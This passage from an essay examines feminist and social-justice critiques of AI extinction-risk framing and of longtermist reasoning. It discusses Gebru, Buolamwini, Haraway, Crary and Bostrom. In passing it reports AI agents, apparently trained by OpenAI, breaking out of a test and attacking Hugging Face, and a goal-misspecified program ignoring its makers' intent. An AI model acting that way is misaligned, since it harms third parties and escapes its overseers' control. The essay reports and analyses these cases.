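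Whittaker's argument is effective against Hinton's remark, because Woodruff's arrest was serious and counting only the end of humanity leaves it out. The argument is weaker as a criticism of everyone who puts extinction first. Shulman and Thornley count extinction because it would reach everybody, including every person on Whittaker's list, rather than because it would reach the rich. They give a poor woman's death the same weight as a billionaire's, and they do not suggest waiting. Whittaker's argument may still explain why the powerful find extinction so absorbing, but that is a claim about psychology and does not help establish how likely extinction is.

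Gebru offers a similar explanation in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She thinks billionaires dwell on the end of the world because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them. She recalled that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, he said that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

Musk and Gebru were using "existential" differently. Musk meant a threat to the species, so a disaster that killed half the world might not qualify. Gebru, like Whittaker, meant threats to the existence of particular people, who can lose everything while humanity survives. Someone who cares about deaths, and not only about the survival of the species, has good reason to find Musk's definition too narrow, but also has reason to care about a disaster that would kill everyone.

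Buolamwini (2023), in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, applies the idea of existential risk to individuals. She does not believe that AI systems threaten humanity as superintelligent agents, but points out that they can kill people without being superintelligent. A car can run over a pedestrian it fails to detect, and a false match can send armed police to the wrong home. Elsewhere she describes the "x-risk" that concerns her as the risk of being "excoded", her term for being harmed by AI systems.

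Buolamwini does not object to preventing catastrophe, and supports a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. She worries that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones draws money and lawmakers' attention away from people who are suffering now. She also says that companies that claim to fear extinction should show they are sincere by no longer releasing the tools they say could cause it. No leading company has done this. Executives usually answer that a less careful rival would take their place. They may believe this, but a company that simply wanted to sell its product would give the same answer.

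### Blame, marketing and the rules

Gebru returned to these arguments in autumn 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents had brought loss of control back into the news. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later Gebru told Democracy Now! that the companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being "liable through existing laws".

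She gave a fuller account in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), where she disputed the usual description of the attack on Hugging Face. She said that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit software weaknesses, that the models did what they had been trained to do, and that the researchers had failed to isolate the test from the internet. She found it absurd to call this an escape by a super-powerful AI, when the obvious question was why the testers had not secured their own laboratory.

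Gebru is right that the word "escape" can hide a person's mistake. But people can blame both the model and the company. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for its bites, and a law could treat the makers of AI agents the same way. Gebru relies on the way executives talk, but she needs evidence that stories about runaway machines make the public or the courts more lenient towards companies. That effect is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving different readers different accounts of the same incident.

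She also told 澎湃新闻 that the warnings are good marketing. If a product might destroy humanity, it must be extraordinarily capable, and a government will want its own side to have it. The companies present themselves as the right people to control a "machine god" that would bring paradise if they controlled it and ruin if anyone else did. On this view, the White House agreement was a performance, and people should be frightened by the absence of real regulation.

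The agreement fits her prediction, since executives spent weeks warning of disaster and then signed standards that bind nobody. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that the executives meant what they said and the administration did not want strict rules. Gebru's own account complicates the marketing explanation. She says that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel have talked this way since 2012, years before there was a chatbot to sell, and that the belief resembles a secular religion. Believers can still profit from their belief, but if she is right, the fear came before the marketing. Marketing also doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue a warning.

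People who want opposite things allege regulatory capture. Fortune (2025) reported that when Anthropic raised the alarm about a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun feared strict rules that would eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and which Meta then published. Gebru fears there will be no strict rules at all. A company might want either outcome, depending on its position in the market. To show capture, a critic would have to trace who asked for a particular rule and who gained from it.

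Gebru makes a more specific complaint about the people who check the companies' work. She told the same interviewer that METR, the evaluation group whose figures appear in many forecasts, depends on effective altruist money. She named Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, and said that evaluators and company staff move in the same social circles. She would rather have experienced cybersecurity specialists do the auditing. Auditors in other industries have to disclose such ties so that readers can judge their independence, though shared funding does not make an evaluation wrong. Her demand for more independent auditing is a good one whether or not AI threatens human extinction.

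### If AI is as powerful as its makers say

Some of the critics' claims do depend on AI being weak. *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) treats "AI" as a marketing term and groups people who promise paradise with people who predict doom, because both exaggerate what the machines can do. Bender and Hanna had not softened by May 2026, when their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) sharply criticized a panel on AI's existential threat convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, so his involvement makes it harder to present existential risk as something only billionaires care about.

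Gebru likewise says that language models remain stochastic parrots. She told 澎湃新闻 that developers have added a great deal to the models of 2020 without changing the underlying mechanism. She cited a recent example that her interviewer had raised. According to American reports, a military AI system had identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and US forces were preparing to board it when an officer discovered that an AI had written the erroneous report on the ship.

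The example is alarming and shows that fluent nonsense remained a serious problem in 2026, but it does not show that the systems are weak. By then AI had solved open problems in mathematics, some with proofs that a computer could check line by line, and a proof that passes such a check is correct whatever produced it. AI agents had also broken into other organisations' computers. "Haphazardly stitching together" phrases describes neither achievement well. Philosophers can still dispute whether the models understand anything, but a system can break into a computer network without understanding it in any deep sense.

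Gebru's reading of the Hugging Face attack implies that the models were good at their task, if OpenAI trained them to exploit weaknesses and they then did so. Her explanation combines a capable system, a goal learned in training and a company too careless to contain the system. People who fear extinction from AI worry about the same combination on a larger scale.

Gebru sets a high standard for evidence against her view. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she says she gives no credit to claims from people who have worked at AI companies unless they publish their data and code for other scientists to examine. She calls AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complains that researchers test models on the data they trained them with. Publication is a fair thing to ask of someone who claims that a model has learned to improve itself. It is a bad requirement for warnings about what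 a company is doing in secret, because the person giving the warning can't publish the company's data.

The burden of proof is another difficulty for her. When journalists ask how she knows that no "machine god" exists, she tells them, according to Duran, that she is not the person they should be asking. This is a sensible rule for extraordinary claims, but the 2023 statement placed the burden of creating safe tools on the companies that build them. If a company must show that its chatbot will not harm a child, it seems that it should also have to show that its agents will stay under control.

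The claims about responsibility and power do not depend on AI being weak, and some become more pressing as it improves. Grok's pictures hurt women because they were convincing. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* reports Whittaker's warning that AI agents built into operating systems threaten privacy and security. An assistant that arranges a dinner needs access to its owner's calendar, messages and bank card. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but not from software on the phone that can read the screen. People will be tempted to give more useful agents wider access, so this danger grows as the technology improves. If a woman is hiding from a violent partner, a single compromised program could reveal where she lives.

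More capable AI could also strengthen the argument about the concentration of power. Gebru objects to the phrase "slowing down AI" because it assumes that AI can develop in only one way, with a few companies building enormous models. She wants small organisations to build small models for particular tasks, and admires Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving languages on a modest budget. If giant models become much better at most things, fewer customers will choose the small ones. The companies that own the giant models will then have more power over everyone else, and the case for making them answer to the law will be stronger than it was in 2021.

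## Feminist analyses of how the framing confers authority

Gebru and Whittaker argue that warnings of extinction help AI companies. Other feminist scholars ask why audiences find the people who give them so authoritative. In 2023 Eleanor Drage, a researcher at Cambridge, discussed the pause letter on the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*. She says that the panel would not let her talk about present risks such as discrimination, kept asking whether everyone was going to die, and answered her points with Musk's opinions.

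In *The Future of Life Open Letter*, an episode of their podcast, Drage and McInerney discuss who counts as an expert. McInerney grants that Geoffrey Hinton is a leading expert on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. But she also considers someone who has spent years studying what a technology does to a community an expert, and she thinks people respect that knowledge less because they don't count it as technical. Neither belittles existential risk, and both work with researchers who study it. Their complaint could be justified even if Hinton is right about the danger.

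Feminist writers explain this authority in four ways. They say that people who warn of extinction speak for "humanity" without admitting that they speak from a particular social position, and that audiences treat abstract risk as a hard, masculine subject and social harm as a soft one. They also say that stories about AI present every relationship as one of domination, and that talk of "the end of the world" overlooks peoples whose worlds colonisers have already destroyed.

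### Who speaks for humanity

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) described how a speaker can gain authority by seeming to have no position. She called this "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples was a *National Geographic* book with pictures of the outer planets and of cells fighting viruses. The pictures look like plain records, although people built the instruments and converted invisible signals into colour. She argued that white men find the trick easiest because audiences treat their position as no position. Her main objection was that nobody can hold such a speaker responsible.

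Haraway called relativism a god trick too, because a person who says that all positions are equal avoids answering for any one of them. She wanted "better accounts of the world". Gebru's *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) likewise urges AI researchers to abandon "the view from nowhere". But it also tells scientists that objectivity does not exist, then describes a kind they can achieve by meeting their responsibilities to other people. Haraway's position is more useful to critics of AI. *Gender Shades*, for example, is persuasive because its error rates hold for anyone who checks them.

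Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a similar complaint from inside the study of existential risk. They argue that the field speaks for humanity while relying on values that few people share. Nick Bostrom, who wrote its most popular definitions, counts as an existential catastrophe any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. By that definition, it would be a catastrophe if people lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this strange. Someone has to decide what counts as "humanity's potential", even though the phrase sounds neutral.

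Their evidence about who holds these values is thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 members who responded were men. The association was for people who hope to transform human beings through technology, so its membership then is weak evidence of who fears AI today.

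The criticism also fits "potential" much better than "extinction". If AI kills everyone, it hardly matters whose values define the loss. But people who warn of extinction do speak for others when they say how much risk is tolerable or what everyone should give up to reduce it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how a catastrophe could happen from the study of what would be bad about it, and they want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking.

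The word "existential" raises the same problem, because Musk used it for threats to the species and Gebru used it for threats to particular people. A panel that accepts Musk's meaning without comment has taken a side before the discussion starts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on language models and ambiguous language, draws on Haraway and Sandra Harding to argue that disagreement helps people find hidden assumptions. People who cannot tolerate several meanings risk returning to a falsely neutral "view from nowhere".

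### Hard risks and soft harms

Klein and D'Ignazio trace the low status of social harm to an old opposition between reason, which people associate with men and call hard, and emotion, which they associate with women and call soft. Klein and D'Ignazio see this ranking in the public argument about AI, where powerful people from dominant groups raised the alarm about hypothetical future harm, while researchers with equal technical expertise, many of them women, queer people or people of colour, pointed to harm already under way.

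Klein and D'Ignazio's best example concerns LAION, a collection of images and captions that developers use to train image generators. Research teams led by Black women first documented misogyny, racism and pictures of rape in such collections. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, the people who ran LAION took notice and withdrew it only after white researchers at Stanford had repeated the work. Prejudice may not be the only reason for the different responses, because the Stanford team reported suspected images of child sexual abuse, which gave the people who ran LAION an urgent legal reason to act.

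Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Calamity Theory*, make the related point that in writing on existential risk "rational means quantification and mathematical calculation", including the probability theory that insurers use. Numbers can give an argument more authority than its evidence warrants. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for lives saved per $100 rest on a guess, yet they look more exact than Daisy Dixon's account of what Grok's users actually did to her.

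*Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026), by three graduate students trained in computer science, gives the fullest recent account of how this ranking might work. Its subject is a practice every programmer depends on, abstraction, which means leaving out some details and stressing others to suit a purpose. The students used autoethnography, a method in which researchers analyse their own experience. They recorded 16 hours of conversation over six months, looked separately for themes in the notes, and agreed on three episodes to describe.

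In one introductory data science course, students had to predict insurance risk from medical records, after first deleting patients whose data lay too far from the norm. Raman and colleagues realised that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. The assignment included a discussion question about what the deletion might do to such patients, but students then had to continue with the "cleaned" data, and an automatic grader left them no way to object. Raman and colleagues learned that a student could acknowledge an ethical problem and then ignore it.

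When some graduate students began to worry about military and police uses of computer vision, established researchers advised them to build "ethical" versions of the technology, and some warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in a research group. Raman and colleagues call the result "testimony abstraction", in which a critic loses credibility because her colleagues treat her as insufficiently technical, or her concerns as naive or emotional. They connect it to Miranda Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice.

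Their account shows how researchers might come to discount social harm, but it draws on the experience of three people at private American universities, so it cannot show how often this happens. The account also describes mainstream AI research, where people work to make systems more capable, and someone who worries about extinction might get a similar reception there.

Raman and colleagues object to "ungrounded" abstraction, which removes details that matter for the purpose at hand, rather than to abstraction itself. This distinction is more useful than a contrast between masculine and feminine thinking, because anyone can apply it to a particular calculation. For example, Shulman and Thornley's assumption that every American runs the same risk is harmless for extinction but not for a famine, which the rich are more likely to survive. A single overall error rate for a face-analysis program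 is a worse abstraction, since it can hide the failures on darker-skinned women that Buolamwini and Gebru exposed by calculating separate rates by skin type and gender.

Calling abstraction masculine also risks repeating the stereotype feminists want to remove. Haraway credited the political theorist Nancy Hartsock with the term "abstract masculinity", but she also complained that opponents of science caricature mathematics. She joked that treating science as mere rhetoric had given feminists "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics". Hilary Greaves's defence of strong longtermism is as abstract as men's writing on the subject.

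Klein and D'Ignazio partly avoid the problem by calling the division between reason and emotion false. They object to how people rank kinds of knowledge, and this objection does not require them to believe that men and women reason differently. But they also list emotion and lived experience among "feminized ways of knowing", and a careless reader could conclude that women's contribution to science is feeling.

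Audiences also do not always treat extinction as the "hard" subject. In an article from September 2026, Ball portrays people who worry about practical problems as sensible and those who fear extinction as having "fantasies". The association between gender and types of risk therefore seems to vary with the audience. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same warning under a man's name and a woman's, presented under each name both as a statistic and as a personal account.

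### Servant or master

Kielos-Marçal (2024), in *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence*, criticises a "patriarchal imagination" in which all relationships are relationships of domination, so AI can only be humanity's servant or its master. Seeing AI as a servant implies that it needs no regulation and Silicon Valley can do as it likes, while seeing it as a future master implies a ban or severe limits. Neither view helps a government write rules for the systems that companies sell now. Kielos-Marçal gives the example of a November 2023 conversation about killer robots between Musk and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in which Sunak took comfort from the off-switches he had seen in films.

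Kielos-Marçal explains the fear of a machine master as projection. She thinks men like Musk assume that a superintelligent machine would conquer and dominate, as they would in its place.

Other writers have found the same pattern. DAME's *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI* sums up the attitude as "Control, never cooperate". It notes that "robot" comes from a Slavic term for forced labour and that Siri and Alexa have feminine names. The critic Katherine Cross reads the film *Her*, in which an AI assistant leaves the man who loves her, as a story about men's fear of real women.

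Some companies build the servant picture into products. *Automating Sexual Injustice* (2026) examines robots designed as submissive women and argues that their design discredits what women know about their own bodies and sexuality. It also argues that the design contributes to what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of an experience. Someone who learns about sex from a machine that never refuses may have a poorer idea of consent. The paper recommends that designers build consent into the robots' behavior.

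McInerney sees the habit of domination in talk of an AI "race". The phrase recalls the nuclear arms race, so it spreads fear and makes AI sound like a weapon. It also encourages companies to compete when they might cooperate, and to treat ethical checks as delays. This criticism doesn't depend on psychology, and people who fear extinction can share it, as Katja Grace's objection to the arms-race comparison shows.

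The projection theory fits the technical argument about misaligned goals much less well. That argument assumes only that power is useful for almost any goal, not that a machine wants to dominate anyone. Kielos-Marçal notices this herself when she discusses Bostrom's story of an AI that destroys civilisation in order to make paper clips. "The machines don't really intend to kill us," she writes, and she calls the destruction a consequence of a system that people created. A conqueror who projected his own character onto a machine would more likely imagine one that enjoyed conquest.

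The same point counts against some men who dismiss the danger. The newsletter Planet Critical reports Yann LeCun's view that AI would have no "desire to dominate", and suggests in reply that a machine without desires would do only as people asked, leaving power with whoever controlled it. Both comments treat desire as decisive. The program that kept heading right after researchers moved its coin had no desires in the ordinary sense, yet it still did not do what its makers wanted. One can also explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without supposing that they craved power over it.

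*DAME* makes a more defensible version of the domination argument when it warns of future robots that learned from "men who fancied themselves kings and captains of industry". This is a claim about training. People who worry about misaligned goals would agree that a system's behaviour depends on what it learns and from whom, but they would add that a machine can also learn a dangerous goal from kind and cooperative people who specify it badly.

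In 2018 Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote a hoax paper, *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, under the name of an invented scholar. To parody the domination reading, they argued that white men fear superintelligence because they expect it to subordinate them as they have subordinated others. By their own account, the paper passed its first round of review at the journal *Feminist Theory*, and the reviewers asked only for a shorter text in the journal's style.

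The parody depends on a pun on "control". AI researchers call the difficulty of making a powerful system do what people intend the "control problem", and the hoaxers treat this as if it meant control over women and minorities. Control in the researchers' sense is like an engineer's control over a car with reliable brakes, which oppresses nobody. The hoax suggests that some reviewers missed the difference, but it doesn't show that the serious versions of the argument are false.

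### Whose world ends

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They examine popular books and articles on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse. They argue that the people who write them care less about the future in general than about "securing white futures", and turn to Black and Indigenous writers for other visions of the future.

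McInerney applies the idea to AI. She cites the Indigenous scholar Grace Dillon, whose anthology *Walking the Clouds* has as a central theme that many Indigenous peoples have already lived through an apocalypse. On this view, writers who call the end of the world unprecedented forget these peoples. Drage and McInerney also object that Bostrom, as they read him, treats genocide as "a drop in the ocean" compared with extinction. According to The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods likewise criticise the assumption that genocides matter less than mass extinctions.

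The objection is also practical, because if "humanity" has endangered itself with AI, no company has to answer for it. Theriault and Mitchell (2020), in *Extinction*, respond to "The Uninhabitable Earth", a widely read essay on climate change, by asking who is doing the dying, and who is making the earth uninhabitable for whom. *Earth beyond repair* finds that American disaster films avoid blaming anyone in particular by imagining "a universal human frailty". Gebru makes the same complaint when people describe an AI company's mistake as an escape by its machines.

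The charge about motives is harder to establish. A critic can find assumptions in a book by reading it closely, but the same assumptions could come from racism, ignorance or a narrow education. *Whose Apocalypse?* goes further and argues that popular apocalyptic narratives act as a form of "white property" by claiming exclusive ownership of how people imagine the end of the world. Extinction would end Black and Indigenous futures too, so someone who prevents it protects those futures whatever their motive.

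Kielos-Marçal writes that people fear "the machines will do to us what we have already done to others". She means this as a diagnosis of patriarchy, but the history of conquest could also make warnings of existential risk from AI more credible. Colonisers with better weapons repeatedly destroyed societies that stood in their way, sometimes without particularly hating them. Descendants of the survivors have good reason to think that a more powerful party with different aims is dangerous. They may also know more than most AI researchers about how communities survive a collapse.

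Scholars who share these political commitments disagree about the idea of apocalypse. *Apocalypse from Below* lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among writers who think apocalyptic politics produces authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but notes that other theorists have begun to defend it. Chipato and Chandler doubt that Black and Indigenous visions of the future avoid the problem, because they too can bring back the modern faith in progress.

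### What the source of a belief can show

Several of these arguments explain where a belief came from. Concluding from such an explanation that the belief is false is the genetic fallacy. Musk might fear AI because he imagines a machine like himself, and AI might still be dangerous. His psychology and the race and gender of the people who signed an open letter don't change the probability that a misaligned system will kill everyone.

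Standpoint theorists reply that they are mainly concerned with which questions people ask and which assumptions go untested. Cremer and Kemp accept both the objection and the reply. They say that a view's unpopularity does not show whether it is right, but that relying only on one unrepresentative view is risky when so much is uncertain.

Some critics of AI safety need a stronger claim than this reply makes. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) applies standpoint theory to giving AI systems the right goals. It holds that a standpoint often brings better knowledge of certain subjects, and that people outside a marginalised group can attain its standpoint too. For example, a Black woman in the United States who has attained such a standpoint will be better at recognising some patterns of behaviour, including actions that help shape an oppressive society.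 She has no obvious advantage in judging whether training has given a model a hidden goal, but she may well be better at judging how a company will treat an employee who reports it, which could also affect the outcome.

The source of a belief also matters when other people have to take it on trust. Anyone can check the error rates in *Gender Shades* or look for a weak step in Carlsmith's argument without knowing who wrote them. Readers can't check Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent in the same way and have to rely on Hubinger's judgement, so it is reasonable to ask who employs Hubinger and whether the colleagues who agree all learned from the same few people. Readers should ask similar questions about a critic who calls the danger negligible. Haraway insisted that the standpoints of subjugated people are "not exempt from critical reexamination".

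### What a feminist research agenda asks

Klein and D'Ignazio turn standpoint theorists' concern with which questions researchers ask into a programme for AI research. Their 2020 book *Data Feminism* set out seven principles, and in 2024 they adapted these to AI and proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent.

*Examining power* means asking who chooses what to study and who benefits. Landlords in the United States use automated services to score tenants on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. While a conventional researcher might ask whether the scores are accurate or biased, Klein and D'Ignazio ask why landlords have such a tool when tenants cannot look up a landlord's record of unfair evictions, and they would design systems for the tenants. *Challenging power* means building such alternatives. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have pooled their data to question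 their employers. But collecting more data is not always better, because being counted may most endanger the people who most need it.

In *Rethinking binaries and hierarchies*, Klein and D'Ignazio point to the skewed gender balance among signatories of the pause letter and among the experts whom Congress invited to testify about AI. They also distrust people who describe AI as magical or mysterious, because such talk discourages users from making demands and persuades lawmakers that they know too little to regulate. Some of the mystery is real, since developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do, but that is a reason to demand more documentation from them.

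*Elevating emotion and embodiment* means treating experience as a source of evidence. Buolamwini found that software failed on her own face, then measured how well it worked on other people's. *Considering context* means asking what unequal conditions produced a dataset. *Making labour visible* means counting the people who label the data, work that often pays little and harms their mental health.

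*Embracing pluralism* has produced the most concrete result. D'Ignazio worked with activists across the Americas who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls. Together they built a program that finds news reports of these killings. The activists refused to automate the work fully because they thought no single definition of feminicide would fit every place, and because they saw recording each death as a way to honour the woman who had died. An engineer working alone might have seen the hours of reading only as a burden to eliminate. Human rights groups around the world now use the program.

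Klein and D'Ignazio admit that participation can be a token gesture or come too late to change anything. It is also harder to arrange for the largest models, which only organisations with enormous computing power can train. Klein and D'Ignazio say little about catastrophic risk, and describing it as "AI robots developing nuclear weapons" misses the argument about misaligned goals. But their questions still apply to it. A company testing agents that could break into other people's computers can ask who might get hurt, whether those people agreed to the risk, and who has the authority to stop the test. Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences of an attack that resulted from a test OpenAI designed.

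## The critique of longtermist moral reasoning

Longtermists multiply a small change in the risk of extinction by an enormous number of future lives. Many critics think the reasoning goes wrong at this step, because a large enough future will outweigh almost any injustice in the present. Others object to what longtermists leave out of their calculations, to what the calculations imply about having children, or to the history of the ideas behind them.

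### When future lives outweigh present ones

Philosophers call adding up benefits to different people *aggregation*. Bostrom supposed that 10¹⁶ people would live in the future if humanity survived. The table shows how small a cut in extinction risk would, on that assumption, do as much good in expectation as saving people's lives today for certain. The last column repeats the calculation for the 8 billion people alive now.

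| Lives saved today for certain | Equally good cut in extinction risk, counting 10¹⁶ future lives | Equally good cut, counting only people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 80 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 8 |

The same calculation applies to injustices that kill nobody. If a wrongful arrest is one hundredth as bad as a death, preventing 10,000 wrongful arrests does as much good as saving 100 lives, and so would cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 trillion. Nobody could detect so small a change, so anyone with a plausible story about how a project might slightly improve humanity's chances can claim that the project matters more than ending the arrests.

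Gebru heard this argument more than a decade ago, as she recalls in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* An acquaintance told her that even a tiny chance that a superintelligent machine would wipe people out made AI the most important cause, because so many people would live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous but harmless, since few people in her field took it seriously. She became alarmed when people with such beliefs began to fund large AI companies.

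In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023), a philosopher at the New School in New York, argues that if a tiny improvement in humanity's chances is worth as much as longtermists claim, it would justify almost any means, including steps that led to the deaths of millions. She accepts that many longtermists oppose such steps, but thinks they offer few safeguards against them.

Critics often cite two passages as evidence that longtermists discount present suffering. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called disasters such as the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS tragic for the people affected, but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He was explaining why people are unprepared for extinction, which nobody can learn to manage by trial and error. Earlier in the paper, he wrote that a disaster humanity could survive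 might still be extremely horrible, and gave the example of a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years.

In context, the remark is less callous but still doubtful. Bostrom reasoned that none of these disasters had greatly changed the total of human happiness and suffering or settled the fate of the species. Yet the Second World War, one of his "ripples", left behind the atomic bomb, and he identified the first atomic explosion as the first existential risk that people created.

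The other passage comes from Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead argued that the indirect effects of helping someone may matter more than the help itself. Curing a child's blindness, for example, also benefits the child's parents, school and future employer, and then everyone they affect. He thought that people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving them might do more for later generations. It therefore seemed more plausible to him that, other things being equal, saving someone in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving someone in a poor one.

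Other things are seldom equal, because the cost of saving a life varies widely. A charity can save a life with bednets for about $4,000, while the American government considers it worth spending at least $7 million to save one. If saving an American did cost $7 million, that person's life would have to matter 1,750 times as much before a donor should choose to save it instead. Crary reports that Beckstead later added a note to the thesis, denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. The thesis also explicitly sets aside questions of justice.

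But the reply about cost does not change the principle. If saving someone matters more the more that person will produce, and people measure production by paid work, then in most countries saving a man would matter more than saving a woman, because women do more of the unpaid work of raising children and caring for the sick. Beckstead does not say this, and could avoid this conclusion by counting unpaid work, but he would still be ranking people by their usefulness. Crary adds that climate deaths fall mainly on racialised and Indigenous people, and that theories which treat those deaths as less urgent than extinction therefore justify talk of a racist strain in longtermism.

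### How longtermists limit the argument

Longtermists can accept *side constraints*, rules that people must not break even for a better result. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Greaves and MacAskill argue separately that some option would be best and that people ought to choose it, so they do not assume that the best outcome always justifies the act.

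Side constraints go a long way towards answering the fear of atrocities committed for longtermist reasons, but they do much less about neglect. They mostly forbid people from doing harm rather than require them to prevent harm done by others, so a foundation that spends nothing on preventing wrongful arrests would not usually violate them.

Moderate longtermists respond to the charge of neglect more directly, by making the future one priority among several. However, giving future people less weight isn't enough on its own. If each of 10¹⁶ future lives counted for a millionth of a present one, together they would still count for 10 billion present lives, more than the number of people alive today. A moderate needs some other limit, such as the view that extra lives add less and less value once there have been enough good ones. Crary thinks her objections apply to both moderate and strong longtermism.

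Opportunities to help the future may also run out. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism. Those arguments do not show that the far future determines the value of nearly every choice, or that it would still do so after society had invested heavily in protecting it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares donors to people in an orchard, who do better by picking the low fruit from many trees than by stripping the largest tree. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people.

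Another limit is that the simplest assumptions supporting Beckstead's thesis lead to what he calls *fanaticism*, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He could avoid this by capping how good an outcome can be, but then people whose future already looked almost perfect would have to refuse even a tiny risk of losing it, whatever they stood to gain. Beckstead found no solution and recommended that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully".

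That sounds like an invitation to do whatever one likes. Brennan admits that people who accept these ideas are embarrassed when someone asks where they stop, but still thinks it reasonable to stop before doing anything monstrous. If someone calculates that they should commit genocide for a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction, the calculation is far more likely to be wrong than the genocide is to be justified.

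Brennan's best reply is the factual point that people who reorganise their lives around AI usually think the danger is substantial and expect the technology well before 2100, rather than seeing a one in a billion chance two centuries away.

A tiny effect from one donor does not by itself make the reasoning fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a $1 billion programme would cut the risk by one in 100,000, which works out at one in a trillion for each $100. People vote for similar reasons, although a single vote almost never decides an election. The calculation becomes suspect when the whole programme has a minute chance of achieving anything, or when nobody has evidence for the estimate.

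### What the calculations leave out

Crary's main objection would still apply if longtermists gave future people no priority. It began as a criticism of effective altruism, which critics now call the institutional critique. The economist Angus Deaton and the political theorist Iason Gabriel were among the first to develop it, in a 2015 debate in *Boston Review*. On this view, effective altruists favour separate measures with countable results, such as medicines or schooling, and neglect the political arrangements that keep people poor. Doing so may weaken the movements and public bodies that could change those arrangements.

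Some effective altruists reply that nothing in principle prevents them from assessing social movements, using methods from sociology or political theory where numbers are inadequate. Crary thinks the problem lies deeper, in their attempt to judge wellbeing from what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". They adopt this view so that they can compare the wellbeing of a farmer in Malawi with that of an animal, or of somebody born in a million years. She argues that people can't properly understand an injustice such as racist policing if, to make a neutral comparison, they set aside its history and how institutions keep it going.

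Her argument extends Haraway's criticism of "the god trick" from science to ethics. It helps explain why the arrest of Porcha Woodruff looks so small in a calculation of wellbeing. Woodruff lost hours and suffered fear and humiliation, which a longtermist can count. But the police also wronged her, and if the six known false arrests reflect a pattern, the wrong concerns how the state treats Black people in general. A sum of good and bad experiences leaves out this wrong, and would be the same if a storm had trapped her in a lift and distressed her just as much.

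Crary goes too far when she says that effective altruists' method disqualifies them from recognising such injustice. A researcher can study the history of policing before estimating and comparing what reforms would achieve. Greaves and MacAskill also separate what is best from what people ought to do, which leaves room for duties of justice. Crary is more convincing about what prominent effective altruists have actually paid attention to.

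Crary's main example is climate change. She complains that MacAskill and Toby Ord ask whether warming would kill everyone or leave a few survivors, and that MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees of warming. The remedies they discuss, such as clean energy and international agreements to cut emissions, would leave existing economic arrangements largely in place. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective charities. He also describes longtermism as an extension of the ideals of civil rights and women's suffrage. She finds this farcical because such movements were fighting for a just future long before longtermists gave the idea a name.

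Brennan argues that longtermism makes climate change more important. Ord estimates that it has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction. Brennan thinks that, with trillions of future lives at stake, this chance should make a longtermist seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists think AI and engineered diseases are even more dangerous, so they do not campaign for a ban. That reasoning is consistent, but it does not justify their indifference to who caused the warming and who suffers from it first.

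*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), which Crary edited with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen, extends the institutional critique to philanthropy. The editors and contributors argue that wealthy donors draw money away from movements for social change, and that these donors like effective altruism because it does not threaten the system that made them rich. Much of this work grew out of disputes about animal charities, so it offers little direct evidence about AI.

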